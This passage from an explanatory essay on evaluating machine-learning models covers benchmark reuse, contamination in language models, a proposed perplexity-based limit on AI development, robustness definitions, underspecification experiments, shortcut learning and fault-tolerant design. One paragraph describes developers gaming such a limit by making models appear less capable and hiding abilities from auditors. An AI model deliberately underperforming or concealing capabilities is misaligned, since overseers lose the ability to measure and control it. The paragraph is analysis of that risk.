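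The bias is real, but it results largely from the tiny test set. With 100 examples and 24 models, Hoeffding's inequality allows errors of up to 18.5 points. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a test set of 10,000 would reduce the bias to about 0.15 points or less. The 24 settings were also a fixed list, so the simulation measures how much luck inflates the best model's score, not the effect of designing each model in response to earlier scores. As the critic acknowledges, Recht could also reply that an inflated score does little harm if the models' ranking stays the same.

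The critic is more optimistic than Recht about data from new sources. Companies often refresh their test sets with recent data and move the old test examples into training. The critic argues that held-out error predicts performance very well if the test set closely matches the conditions of use and those conditions change only modestly. This is probably the strongest practical case for held-out error, though it works only where new labels keep arriving.

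Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *The worst of both worlds*. They compare machine learning with psychology, where many published findings failed to replicate, and argue that researchers in both fields become overconfident because they trust conventional procedures. In machine learning, one such procedure is the train-test split, which cannot protect against decisions that people make about the data. For example, researchers have removed awkward artefacts from translation data in ways that made the prediction problem easier. The resulting score may be a sound estimate of performance on the cleaned data, but readers will tend to take it as a claim about translation in general.

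### Contamination in language models

The evidence on reuse dates from 2019 to 2022 and comes mostly from models whose training data the experimenters knew. Large language models are harder to test. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt points out that these models train on huge, minimally curated collections of web pages. Evaluators therefore don't know what a model has already seen, and can't control it. Hardt warns that some models have seen more data resembling the test task than others, which skews comparisons between them and threatens the validity of their rankings.

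The simplest form of the problem is contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data. Suppose one model can answer 70% of unfamiliar questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. A better model that has seen none of the questions and answers 74% of them will rank below it. A larger test set would not help if the same share of it had leaked. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply, because the model depends on the test examples even if nobody has looked at a test score.

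Hardt's concern is broader than this, since a model may have been trained on similar questions without having seen the exact ones in the test. The guarantee still holds then, and the score is a fair estimate of how the model does on questions of that kind. But if only one of two models has had this training, comparing their scores may mislead someone who wants to know which model learns better or will be more useful on another task.

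Unequal practice weakens the most encouraging finding of the earlier studies, that models keep their rankings even when their scores fall. The ImageNet models lost accuracy together on the new images, but language models from different companies may have had very different amounts of practice, so a new test could reorder them. Writing the questions after the models have finished training prevents direct contamination, and using a competition's final questions only once prevents reuse. Neither step equalises practice, which would require evaluators to give each model the same preparation before the test.

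Recht does not extend the case for benchmarks to generative AI as a product. In another post, Recht writes that people judge coding agents by programmers' experiences and managers' "fever dreams", and predicts that customers will decide the technology's value by what they pay for, without help from any leaderboard.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a held-out score to decide when AI developers should stop and wait. The proposal concerns how capable models are, not how robust, and a model with an excellent score could still fail when conditions change.

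The score is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over a passage, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives every correct token a probability of one half, the log-perplexity is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model's log-perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, is also known as its pretraining loss.

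In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly harness an ability that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published scores for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed held-out set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

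Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the measure on November 30 as their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

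Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a limit on pretraining would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own difficulties in making models behave as intended. Anthropic also sees a problem in that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

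OpenAI's own models show how much the score can miss. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful and thinks comparisons between successive models in one family matter most at first.

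Comparisons between companies are harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage, with −ln(p) summing to 120. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.60, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily produce a shared data set for testing every company.

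Larsen and colleagues are more worried about gaming. Ordinary benchmarks give people a reason to make their models look better than they are, which fresh held-out data help to expose, but a limit on capability would give labs a reason to make their models look worse. They give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity on such text is infinite, yet it could be almost as capable as before. An auditor would easily notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the training code and data, or training the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They still support the proposal because they expect that even a flawed standard would slow development and that developers could improve the standard over time.

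## The case for testing robustness separately

Most defenders of held-out error accept that it cannot predict how a model will do on data from a different source. Their critics conclude that robustness needs separate tests, in which testers deliberately change something about the data. The critics argue partly from the meaning of "robustness" and partly from experiments in which models with the same held-out score behaved differently once conditions changed.

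### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling a model "robust" says little until one adds what stays stable, under which changes and how closely. They call the thing that should stay stable the target and the thing that changes the modifier. The domain is the range of changes that count, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable change in the target. In simplified form, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

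distance(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ tolerance, for every m in the domain.

"Setting M to m" describes an intervention, but nobody has to carry it out. It is enough that the target would stay stable if someone did.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and the model is right 94% of the time with the hospital's current camera. The hospital plans to buy one of three new cameras, and its doctors would accept a drop in accuracy of up to 2 percentage points. The target is accuracy, the modifier is the camera, the domain is the three new cameras and the tolerance is 2 points. If accuracy with the new cameras is 94%, 93% and 90%, the model is not robust, because every camera in the domain has to be within the tolerance and the third loses 4 points. This is true even though the average loss is below 2 points. If the hospital rules out the third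 camera, the model is robust over the smaller domain.

The right tolerance depends on how much harm errors would do. Freiesleben and Grote would set it lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects e-mails from fraudulent academic publishers. Their formula counts gains in accuracy as well as losses, so strictly a camera that raised accuracy to 97% would also exceed the 2-point tolerance. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, avoid this by requiring only that performance not fall below a permitted level.

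The target can also be a model's individual predictions or the explanations people extract from it. Stability is not always desirable, however. Freiesleben and Grote mention saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that a model relied on. Some of these maps hardly change when researchers alter the model, which suggests that they provide little information about it.

### Necessary but not sufficient

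Freiesleben and Grote hold that good performance on held-out data is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because a held-out test leaves the modifier (the factor whose changes the model should withstand) unchanged. They cite a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because clinics had taken them in poor light.

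The argument that good held-out performance is necessary for robustness starts from the fact that robustness is measured relative to the model's original performance. A model that fits its training data poorly will most likely do poorly after a shift too, so there is little performance to preserve. But the formula sets no minimum for that original performance. On a two-class task, a model that guesses by coin toss is right half the time before and after any shift, so it meets any tolerance. Good held-out performance is therefore better seen as necessary for robustness to be worth having than as something the definition requires.

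The model with the lower held-out error can also be the less robust one. With a tolerance of 5 points, Model B, which used the animal's shape, is robust and Model A, which used the background, is not, although B's held-out error is twice A's. Freiesleben and Grote's claim is consistent with this example if it means that a model's held-out error must be below some threshold, and if B's 10% error is low enough.

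### How one pipeline can produce different models

A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. When those models behave differently in other conditions, the held-out score does not show which kind of model the pipeline has returned.

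D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with forecasts of an epidemic. At first, almost everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person is infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Yet in the standard model of an epidemic, the ten-day disease infects about 30% of the population at once at its peak, and the two-day disease less than 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

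A neural network has many parameters, and a random seed sets their starting values, so two training runs with different seeds produce different networks from the same data. To test whether this matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in the seed or a similar detail, and checked that their held-out scores nearly agreed. They then gave the models stress tests, which are evaluations of a particular behaviour, such as coping with blurred pictures. Underspecification shows up as a wide spread of stress-test scores that the held-out scores do not predict.

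### The experiments

For image classification, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. The stress tests used corrupted versions of the ImageNet test pictures and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

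| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on the held-out test, and a copy's held-out score did not clearly predict its score on pixelated pictures. The effect was milder on ObjectNet, where BiT copies that scored higher on held-out pictures also tended to score higher. Two ResNet copies disagreed on 16% of ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures, though some of that increase must come from ObjectNet being harder, since models that are wrong more often have more chances to disagree.

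However, the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet copy's accuracy by 56 points, and a copy two standard deviations above the average would have scored only about 5 points higher. D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing the seed explores a small part of the range of models a pipeline could return, and they expect other routine choices, such as the optimisation method, to reveal more variation.

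Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs from four types of camera, then tested them on a fifth type. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the smaller sample would not easily explain the difference in variation (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly trustworthy probabilities on all the familiar cameras, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities clearly differed on the new one.

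The evidence from ten models for skin conditions is weaker. Their accuracy varied more than expected in one of four patient groups defined by skin type (p = 0.03). With four groups, a result that extreme would turn up by chance in at least one of them about one time in nine.

For language, the researchers trained five copies of BERT, a network that learns from large amounts of text, and adapted each copy 20 times to the same task. The resulting 100 models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All of them scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their scores differed much more on stress tests, where the sentences contained spelling mistakes or meaningless additions, or shared many words without one following from the other. The rank correlation between standard and stress-test scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.43, and was below 0.2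 on most stress tests.

Another 100 models identified which person a pronoun referred to with accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The correlation between a model's preference for "he" or "she" for each occupation and the actual share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, so high accuracy did not require a strong reliance on stereotypes.

The largest data set held the health records of 703,782 American patients. Fifteen models, built from three types of network with five random seeds each, predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that rewards catching cases without raising false alarms. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more. Two models that differed only in their seed mostly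 changed their decisions for different patients or at different times. The models had partly learned the hospitals' routines, such as doctors ordering extra tests at unusual hours for patients who need closer watching.

### Ambiguous data and misleading data

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong feature. One skin-cancer model relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink carried information from the doctors' examinations, so a model could get the best possible held-out score only by using it. In practice, the model would be used before anyone had drawn on the patient. Every well-trained copy of such a model should fail in the same way.

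In underspecification, the wrong feature fits the data as well as the right one. Model A's failure is structural instead, because background predicted the label better than shape did in the collected pictures. If each had predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, training could have produced a model that relied on either one, and the held-out score would have been the same.

The two problems also have different remedies. Training a model not to use the ink lowers its held-out accuracy, but choosing well among models with equal held-out accuracy need not. When D'Amour and colleagues retrained a kidney model without the time of day, it did as well as before on held-out data. We cannot always use a stress test to distinguish the two problems. If all copies of a model fail, relying on the wrong feature may have improved accuracy on the data, or the network's design may have led every copy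 to rely on it.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not what the task is about, as Model A does. A well-known case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only about 1% of the others.

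Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined test set. A neural network could recognise which of these two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but most regions of the image were each enough to identify the hospital.

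A network trained to find pneumonia at both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital is no help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It therefore ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it did within the original hospitals, and comparisons between hospitals had inflated the 0.931. Networks trained at only one of the hospitals had smaller drops in Indiana but also lower AUCs there, at 0.725 and 0.756. The combined network may therefore have performed best in Indiana despite having the largest drop, which a robustness test that reports only the drop would not show. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, though, so the differences could be due to chance.

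A second experiment gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while varying the rate at each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, held-out | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
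| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on held-out images and worse in Indiana. Each Indiana figure is uncertain by almost 0.1, but all four unbalanced groups show the same pattern. Anyone choosing among the five networks by held-out AUC would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. Zech and colleagues stress that this was not ordinary overfitting, because every score comes from images kept out of training.

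Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. A network that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

### Measuring underspecification

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, propose a formal measure of how much the data leave open. Let H be the set of all models that a given type of network can represent. H′ is the largest subset of H in which every model has training and validation errors below small thresholds, and any two models give different predictions on nearly all inputs from the shifted distribution. Then

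degree of underspecification = volume(H′) / volume(H).

A larger ratio means chance has more influence on which model training returns. But the condition on predictions seems too strong if taken literally. Teney and colleagues define the measure for tasks with two labels, where at least two of any three models must agree on each input. H′ could therefore never contain more than two models with different predictions, however ambiguous the data.

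In practice they estimate the ambiguity by seeing how many distinct models they can train. They train several networks together and penalise any pair that responds to the same changes in the input. Each network's gradient describes how its output changes as each pixel changes. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients. The penalty is 1 if the networks respond to the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 if their responses are unrelated. A second penalty discourages networks from relying on patterns that don't vary in natural pictures, such as isolated pixels.

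One experiment tested this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four matched the label, so a network could predict it from any one of them. In each of four tests, only one picture still matched the label. Networks trained in the ordinary way from different starting points all learned only the handwritten digit, scoring 99.8% when it determined the label and about 50% otherwise. Eight networks trained with the penalties and then refined included, for each picture, one that scored within two percentage points of networks trained directly for that test. Comparing seeds can therefore miss ambiguity when every run learns the same easy feature.

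The method also found varied models for detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Their accuracy at new hospitals was unrelated to their accuracy on held-out images from the original hospitals, and the best model for one group of new hospitals was usually not the best for another. In the final test, the ordinary model was right 68.4% of the time and the best alternative 82.5%, but finding that alternative required labels from the new hospitals. A small number of labels might be enough, since accuracy on 1% of the new images, fewer than a thousand, predicted accuracy on the rest almost perfectly.

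### Tests on newer models

More recent work suggests that increasing model size removes some of the ambiguity. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked language models that differed only in their random seed. The models' predictions first converged, then diverged. Larger models converged again faster late in training, while the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

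Few people could afford to train a leading model fifty times, so tests of such systems usually compare different models with similar scores. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice medical questions with images, then removed the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored about 85% on a benchmark called JAMA when they had the images. Without them, Gemini's score fell by 9.9 points and o3's by only 2.1. On another benchmark, NEJM, the three best models lost similar amounts, between 13 and 15 points, so models with similar scores do not always differ on this test.

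A model that answers a question about an X-ray just as well without the image may be using some other cue, so a small loss in accuracy is not necessarily a good sign. Gu and colleagues selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered from the text alone. GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with the image and 38% without it. Guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the better response.

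They also replaced each image in 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, so the drop may not be due entirely to reliance on learned associations.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six benchmarks, the models tested kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. This ratio includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

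Guessing can't explain their most striking result. They trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it outscored every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions shared the training questions' wording and structure, so a model could learn to exploit these patterns without seeing an X-ray. Newer systems have since replaced the ones in both studies, but the benchmark has the same flaw whichever system is tested.

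Something like underspecification also arises when developers describe good behaviour in writing. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's published specification. In some scenarios, the models' responses took very different approaches, yet all passed the compliance checks. These models differed in more than their random seeds, but the specification similarly did not determine which behaviour users would get.

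### Changes that nobody foresaw

Nobody can list every change a model will encounter. The hospital could test three cameras and then have trouble with a fourth, or with new lighting. Freiesleben and Grote accept this and think it is why a claim of robustness needs a limited domain. Every model does badly on some distributions, so robustness to everything is impossible. Grote, Genin and Sullivan conclude in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that testers lack theoretical guarantees and so have to proceed by trial and error, testing the changes they can reasonably expect.

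A robustness claim is at least checkable if it states a domain and a tolerance. D'Amour and colleagues describe such a claim as a contract that a stress test can show to be false. For example, a test can disprove the claim that "accuracy falls by no more than 2 points on these three cameras", and the hospital can see from its wording that nobody has checked the fourth camera. If the claim is only that the model is robust, no test can disprove it and the hospital can't see what was left unchecked.

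Checking robustness can require a lot of labelled data. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring accuracy to within 2 points with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 labelled pictures from each camera. D'Amour and colleagues had 287 pictures from their new camera, which gives a margin of 8 points, too wide to verify a 2-point tolerance.

Ben Braiek and Khomh suggest using chosen distortions as stand-ins for unforeseen changes. One of the scores they describe divides accuracy after a distortion by accuracy before it. For the ResNet copies this gives 0.26 for pixelation and 0.80 for altered brightness, so an average score depends heavily on which distortions the tester includes. Testers who use this approach must also assume that a model that stays accurate under the chosen distortions will stay accurate under others. D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between stress tests among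 models with equal held-out scores, which makes distortions a poor way to choose between seeds. Distortions may be more useful for comparing very different models, since BiT beat ResNet on every test in the table. D'Amour and colleagues recommend designing stress tests around the needs of each application instead of using a standard set.

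## The case for tolerating error

Nobody can list every change a system will encounter, so some engineers try to build systems that can go wrong in small ways without failing as a whole. The idea is older than most of machine learning and comes largely from computer and software designers. But "tolerating error" can mean at least five things, and an argument for one may not support another. The case for building systems that survive small faults may therefore not show that a learned model should make some mistakes in order to be robust.

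| What one accepts | Example |
|---|---|
| Some training error | Fitting a straight line to the five points, though it misses all of them |
| Noisy data | Training on photographs when some of the labels are wrong |
| Errors in components | Running a computer that still gets the right answer when one of its circuits fails |
| A worse score, in exchange for something else | Choosing Model B over Model A, because B's higher error stays the same when the backgrounds change |
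| Wrong outputs that someone can catch | Using a rough translation that an editor will check |

Leaving some training error needs little defence, because held-out error already rewards it, as it did with the straight line and the polynomial.

The case for accepting noisy data is also familiar. If five people label a photograph and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if all five misread the same photographs, asking more people like them won't help. Most of the well-known arguments are about the other three kinds of tolerance, which are more controversial.

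### Turing on infallibility

Alan Turing argued for tolerating wrong outputs from machines in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* includes his statement there that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

Turing was answering an objection from logic. For certain formal systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give no answer. The objection was that a human mathematician would keep looking for new methods. Turing replied that we could let the machine answer anyway and occasionally be wrong, since mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods. KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* recounts that Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine and wanted one that could "learn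 from experience".

The case for tolerating error is an argument for accepting some wrong outputs, especially from a machine that can learn from them. It doesn't imply that a machine is intelligent because it makes mistakes, and it doesn't concern whether a machine keeps working when conditions change.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that living things and computers deal with faulty components in opposite ways. An organism keeps the effects of a fault small and repairs it at leisure, whereas engineers designed computers to make every error as conspicuous as possible, so that they could find the faulty part before a second fault made the first much harder to trace.

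One of the lecture's examples is a nerve that signals blood pressure by how often it fires, a method far less efficient than binary digits but far safer. Sending a number of about a million by counting takes about a million pulses, whereas binary needs only 20 digits. But losing one pulse changes the number by one, while an error in the first binary digit changes it by more than half a million.

In the lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) described error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an accident that interferes with it. He asked how reliable a machine can be if each of its parts fails with probability ε every time it operates, independently of everything else.

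The simplest remedy is to build three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The component that counts the votes can also fail, which turns a right result into a wrong one or the reverse. The probability of a wrong output is therefore

ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³).

Suppose each copy is wrong 10% of the time and the vote counter fails 1% of the time. One vote reduces the error to 3.7%, and a second round of voting, among three such systems, reduces it to 1.4%. Further rounds bring it close to 1%, but never below, because the last vote counter can always fail. If the counter fails 20% of the time, the first vote raises the error from 10% to 22%, the second raises it to 27%, and eventually the output is no better than a coin toss, as happens whenever the counter's failure rate is one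 in six or higher.

Voting can limit errors, but von Neumann's full construction works only if each part fails less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly triples the number of parts for each extra step in a calculation, so 160 consecutive steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

A better method, which von Neumann called multiplexing, sends every signal along a bundle of many lines. If at least 93% of the lines are active, the signal means "yes", and if at most 7% are active, it means "no". Anything in between is a malfunction. After each operation, extra components push the bundle back towards one extreme. No single part can spoil the result, so the error can fall below ε. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 2.7% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about two out of ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum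 tubes would need about 14,000 copies of each line to run for eight hours between errors.

These results support tolerating errors in components, but only as part of building a machine that makes almost none. They also assume that the parts fail independently. Von Neumann called this unrealistic because a part's chance of failure can vary with its inputs, history and surroundings. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch later recalled, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, that von Neumann was unhappy with the findings because they required better neurons than one could expect in a real brain.

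### Sorting cards with a faulty comparator

Redundancy takes extra time or equipment, so programmers usually try to remove it. In *Beyond efficiency*, Ackley (2013) argues that removing it makes software fragile, and demonstrates this by sorting a shuffled deck of 52 cards.

A sorting program repeatedly compares two cards to decide which should come first. Quicksort and merge sort make few comparisons, and may move a card a long way because of one of them. Bubble sort, which computer scientists mock for being so slow on long lists, goes through the deck again and again, swapping neighbouring cards that are in the wrong order.

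Ackley made the component that compares cards give a random answer 10% of the time. The error score was the total distance of all the cards from their proper places, which is 0 for a sorted deck, about 900 on average for a randomly shuffled one, and 1,352 for a reversed one. Over 1,000 shuffles, bubble sort ended with clearly less error than either of the efficient methods. It often compares the same cards again, so it can undo mistakes, and each mistake moves a card by only one place.

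Ackley then made the comparator also repeat its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, but quick sort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's 650.

The gap has a simple remedy when the faults are independent. Ackley found that quick sort and merge sort became competitive if they made each comparison six times and used the most common answer. This suggests that bubble sort's advantage came largely from making more comparisons. On 52 cards, a plain bubble sort makes about 1,300 comparisons or more and merge sort makes about 230, so repeating each one six times gives merge sort roughly as many. Ackley calls the remedy a "cheap hack" because real faults often come in bursts. With the comparator that repeated itself, these versions of quick sort and merge sort still had errors above 250.

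Inefficiency doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009) added random noise to the numbers being compared, which made mistakes most likely between close values. Bubble sort also coped better than merge sort or quick sort in this test. But insertion sort, another slow method, was inaccurate because one wrong comparison could affect the places of many other items. The most accurate method was a round-robin tournament, which compares every pair once and ranks the items by their number of wins. It needed no more comparisons than bubble sort. Merge sort was the best compromise between accuracy and speed.

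Both experiments support giving up speed to limit the damage from faulty components. The extra comparisons help when they can correct earlier mistakes, as they do in bubble sort and the round robin but apparently not in insertion sort.

### Acceptable behaviour in unforeseen situations

Sussman (2007), in *Building Robust Systems*, defines a robust system as one that behaves acceptably in a larger class of situations than its designers anticipated. This is harder to check than a claim limited to stated conditions, such as the hospital's three cameras, because nobody can list unanticipated situations in advance.

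Sussman takes inspiration from biology, where organisms often have several different ways to meet the same need. People can get energy from carbohydrates, fats or proteins, for example, and the body processes each with different machinery. Engineers usually consider several designs and then build only one. Sussman suggests keeping several independently designed programs, running them all on each problem and choosing the best answer, or taking a vote if there is no better way to choose.

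Sussman also argues that insisting on proofs of correctness makes systems brittle. Proofs are easier for specialised parts in restricted circumstances than for general ones, so the requirement encourages engineers to make everything as specialised as possible. Sussman considers proofs essential for some critical components. But if an aircraft suffers damage that nobody foresaw, we want the autopilot to try to fly it, even though no proof covers the situation.

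Sussman admits that this requires extra parts and reduces certainty. A program written for ordinary numbers may give wrong results when someone extends it to matrices, because the order of multiplication matters for matrices. His argument therefore supports accepting lower efficiency and weaker guarantees for a chance of coping with unforeseen situations, but it gives no reason to want the autopilot to make mistakes in an undamaged aircraft.

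Another approach is to decide in advance which outputs would be unacceptable. Rinard's *Building Resilient Systems Using Acceptability-Oriented Computing* describes a small, buggy program that stores numbers under names. In one run, a user stores the numbers 10, 11 and 12, deletes them and asks for one of them again. The program should return 0, meaning there is no entry, but it returns 2. Rinard adds a filter that replaces any number outside the range of those stored so far with 0. This corrects the answer without fixing the bug, but the filter could not have caught a wrong answer of 11.

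Rinard's filter is a reason to tolerate wrong outputs only to the extent that something can catch them. It also hides faults, unlike early computers, whose errors were conspicuous, so a system may become mostly broken before anyone repairs it. Another of Rinard's repair programs therefore logs every change it makes.

Some products can tolerate error because an incomplete answer is good enough. Linden notes in *Embracing Noise or Why Computer Scientists Should Stop Worrying* that a search engine sends each query to hundreds or thousands of machines and ignores those that are slow to reply. Users get a slightly incomplete answer sooner, which works because they value speed and rarely need every relevant page. A program that checks whether two medicines are safe together could not sacrifice completeness for speed.

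### Tuning a system to the disturbances one expects

Ackley suggests highly optimised tolerance as a starting point for a more general account of the trade-off between efficiency and robustness. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle published this theory in 1999. It holds that design or natural selection can make a system very good at withstanding particular disturbances, but that the system may then be extremely sensitive to others and to flaws in its own design. Carlson and Doyle illustrated this with models of forest fires, in which the designer places firebreaks where they will save the most trees.

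Imagine a forest divided by a river, with a row of 100 trees on each side. A spark sets one tree alight, and the fire burns every tree up to the nearest firebreak in each direction. The foresters can afford eight firebreaks, and they know that 99% of sparks land on the west side.

| | Average loss with the expected sparks | Average loss if all sparks land in the east |
|---|---|---|
| All eight firebreaks in the west | 12 trees | 100 trees |
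| Four on each side | 20 trees | 20 trees |

Putting all eight in the west is the best plan for the expected sparks. Spreading them evenly loses more trees in ordinary years, but it doesn't depend on where the sparks land.

Model A, which relied on the background, is like the first plan, and so are the pneumonia networks that relied on the hospital.

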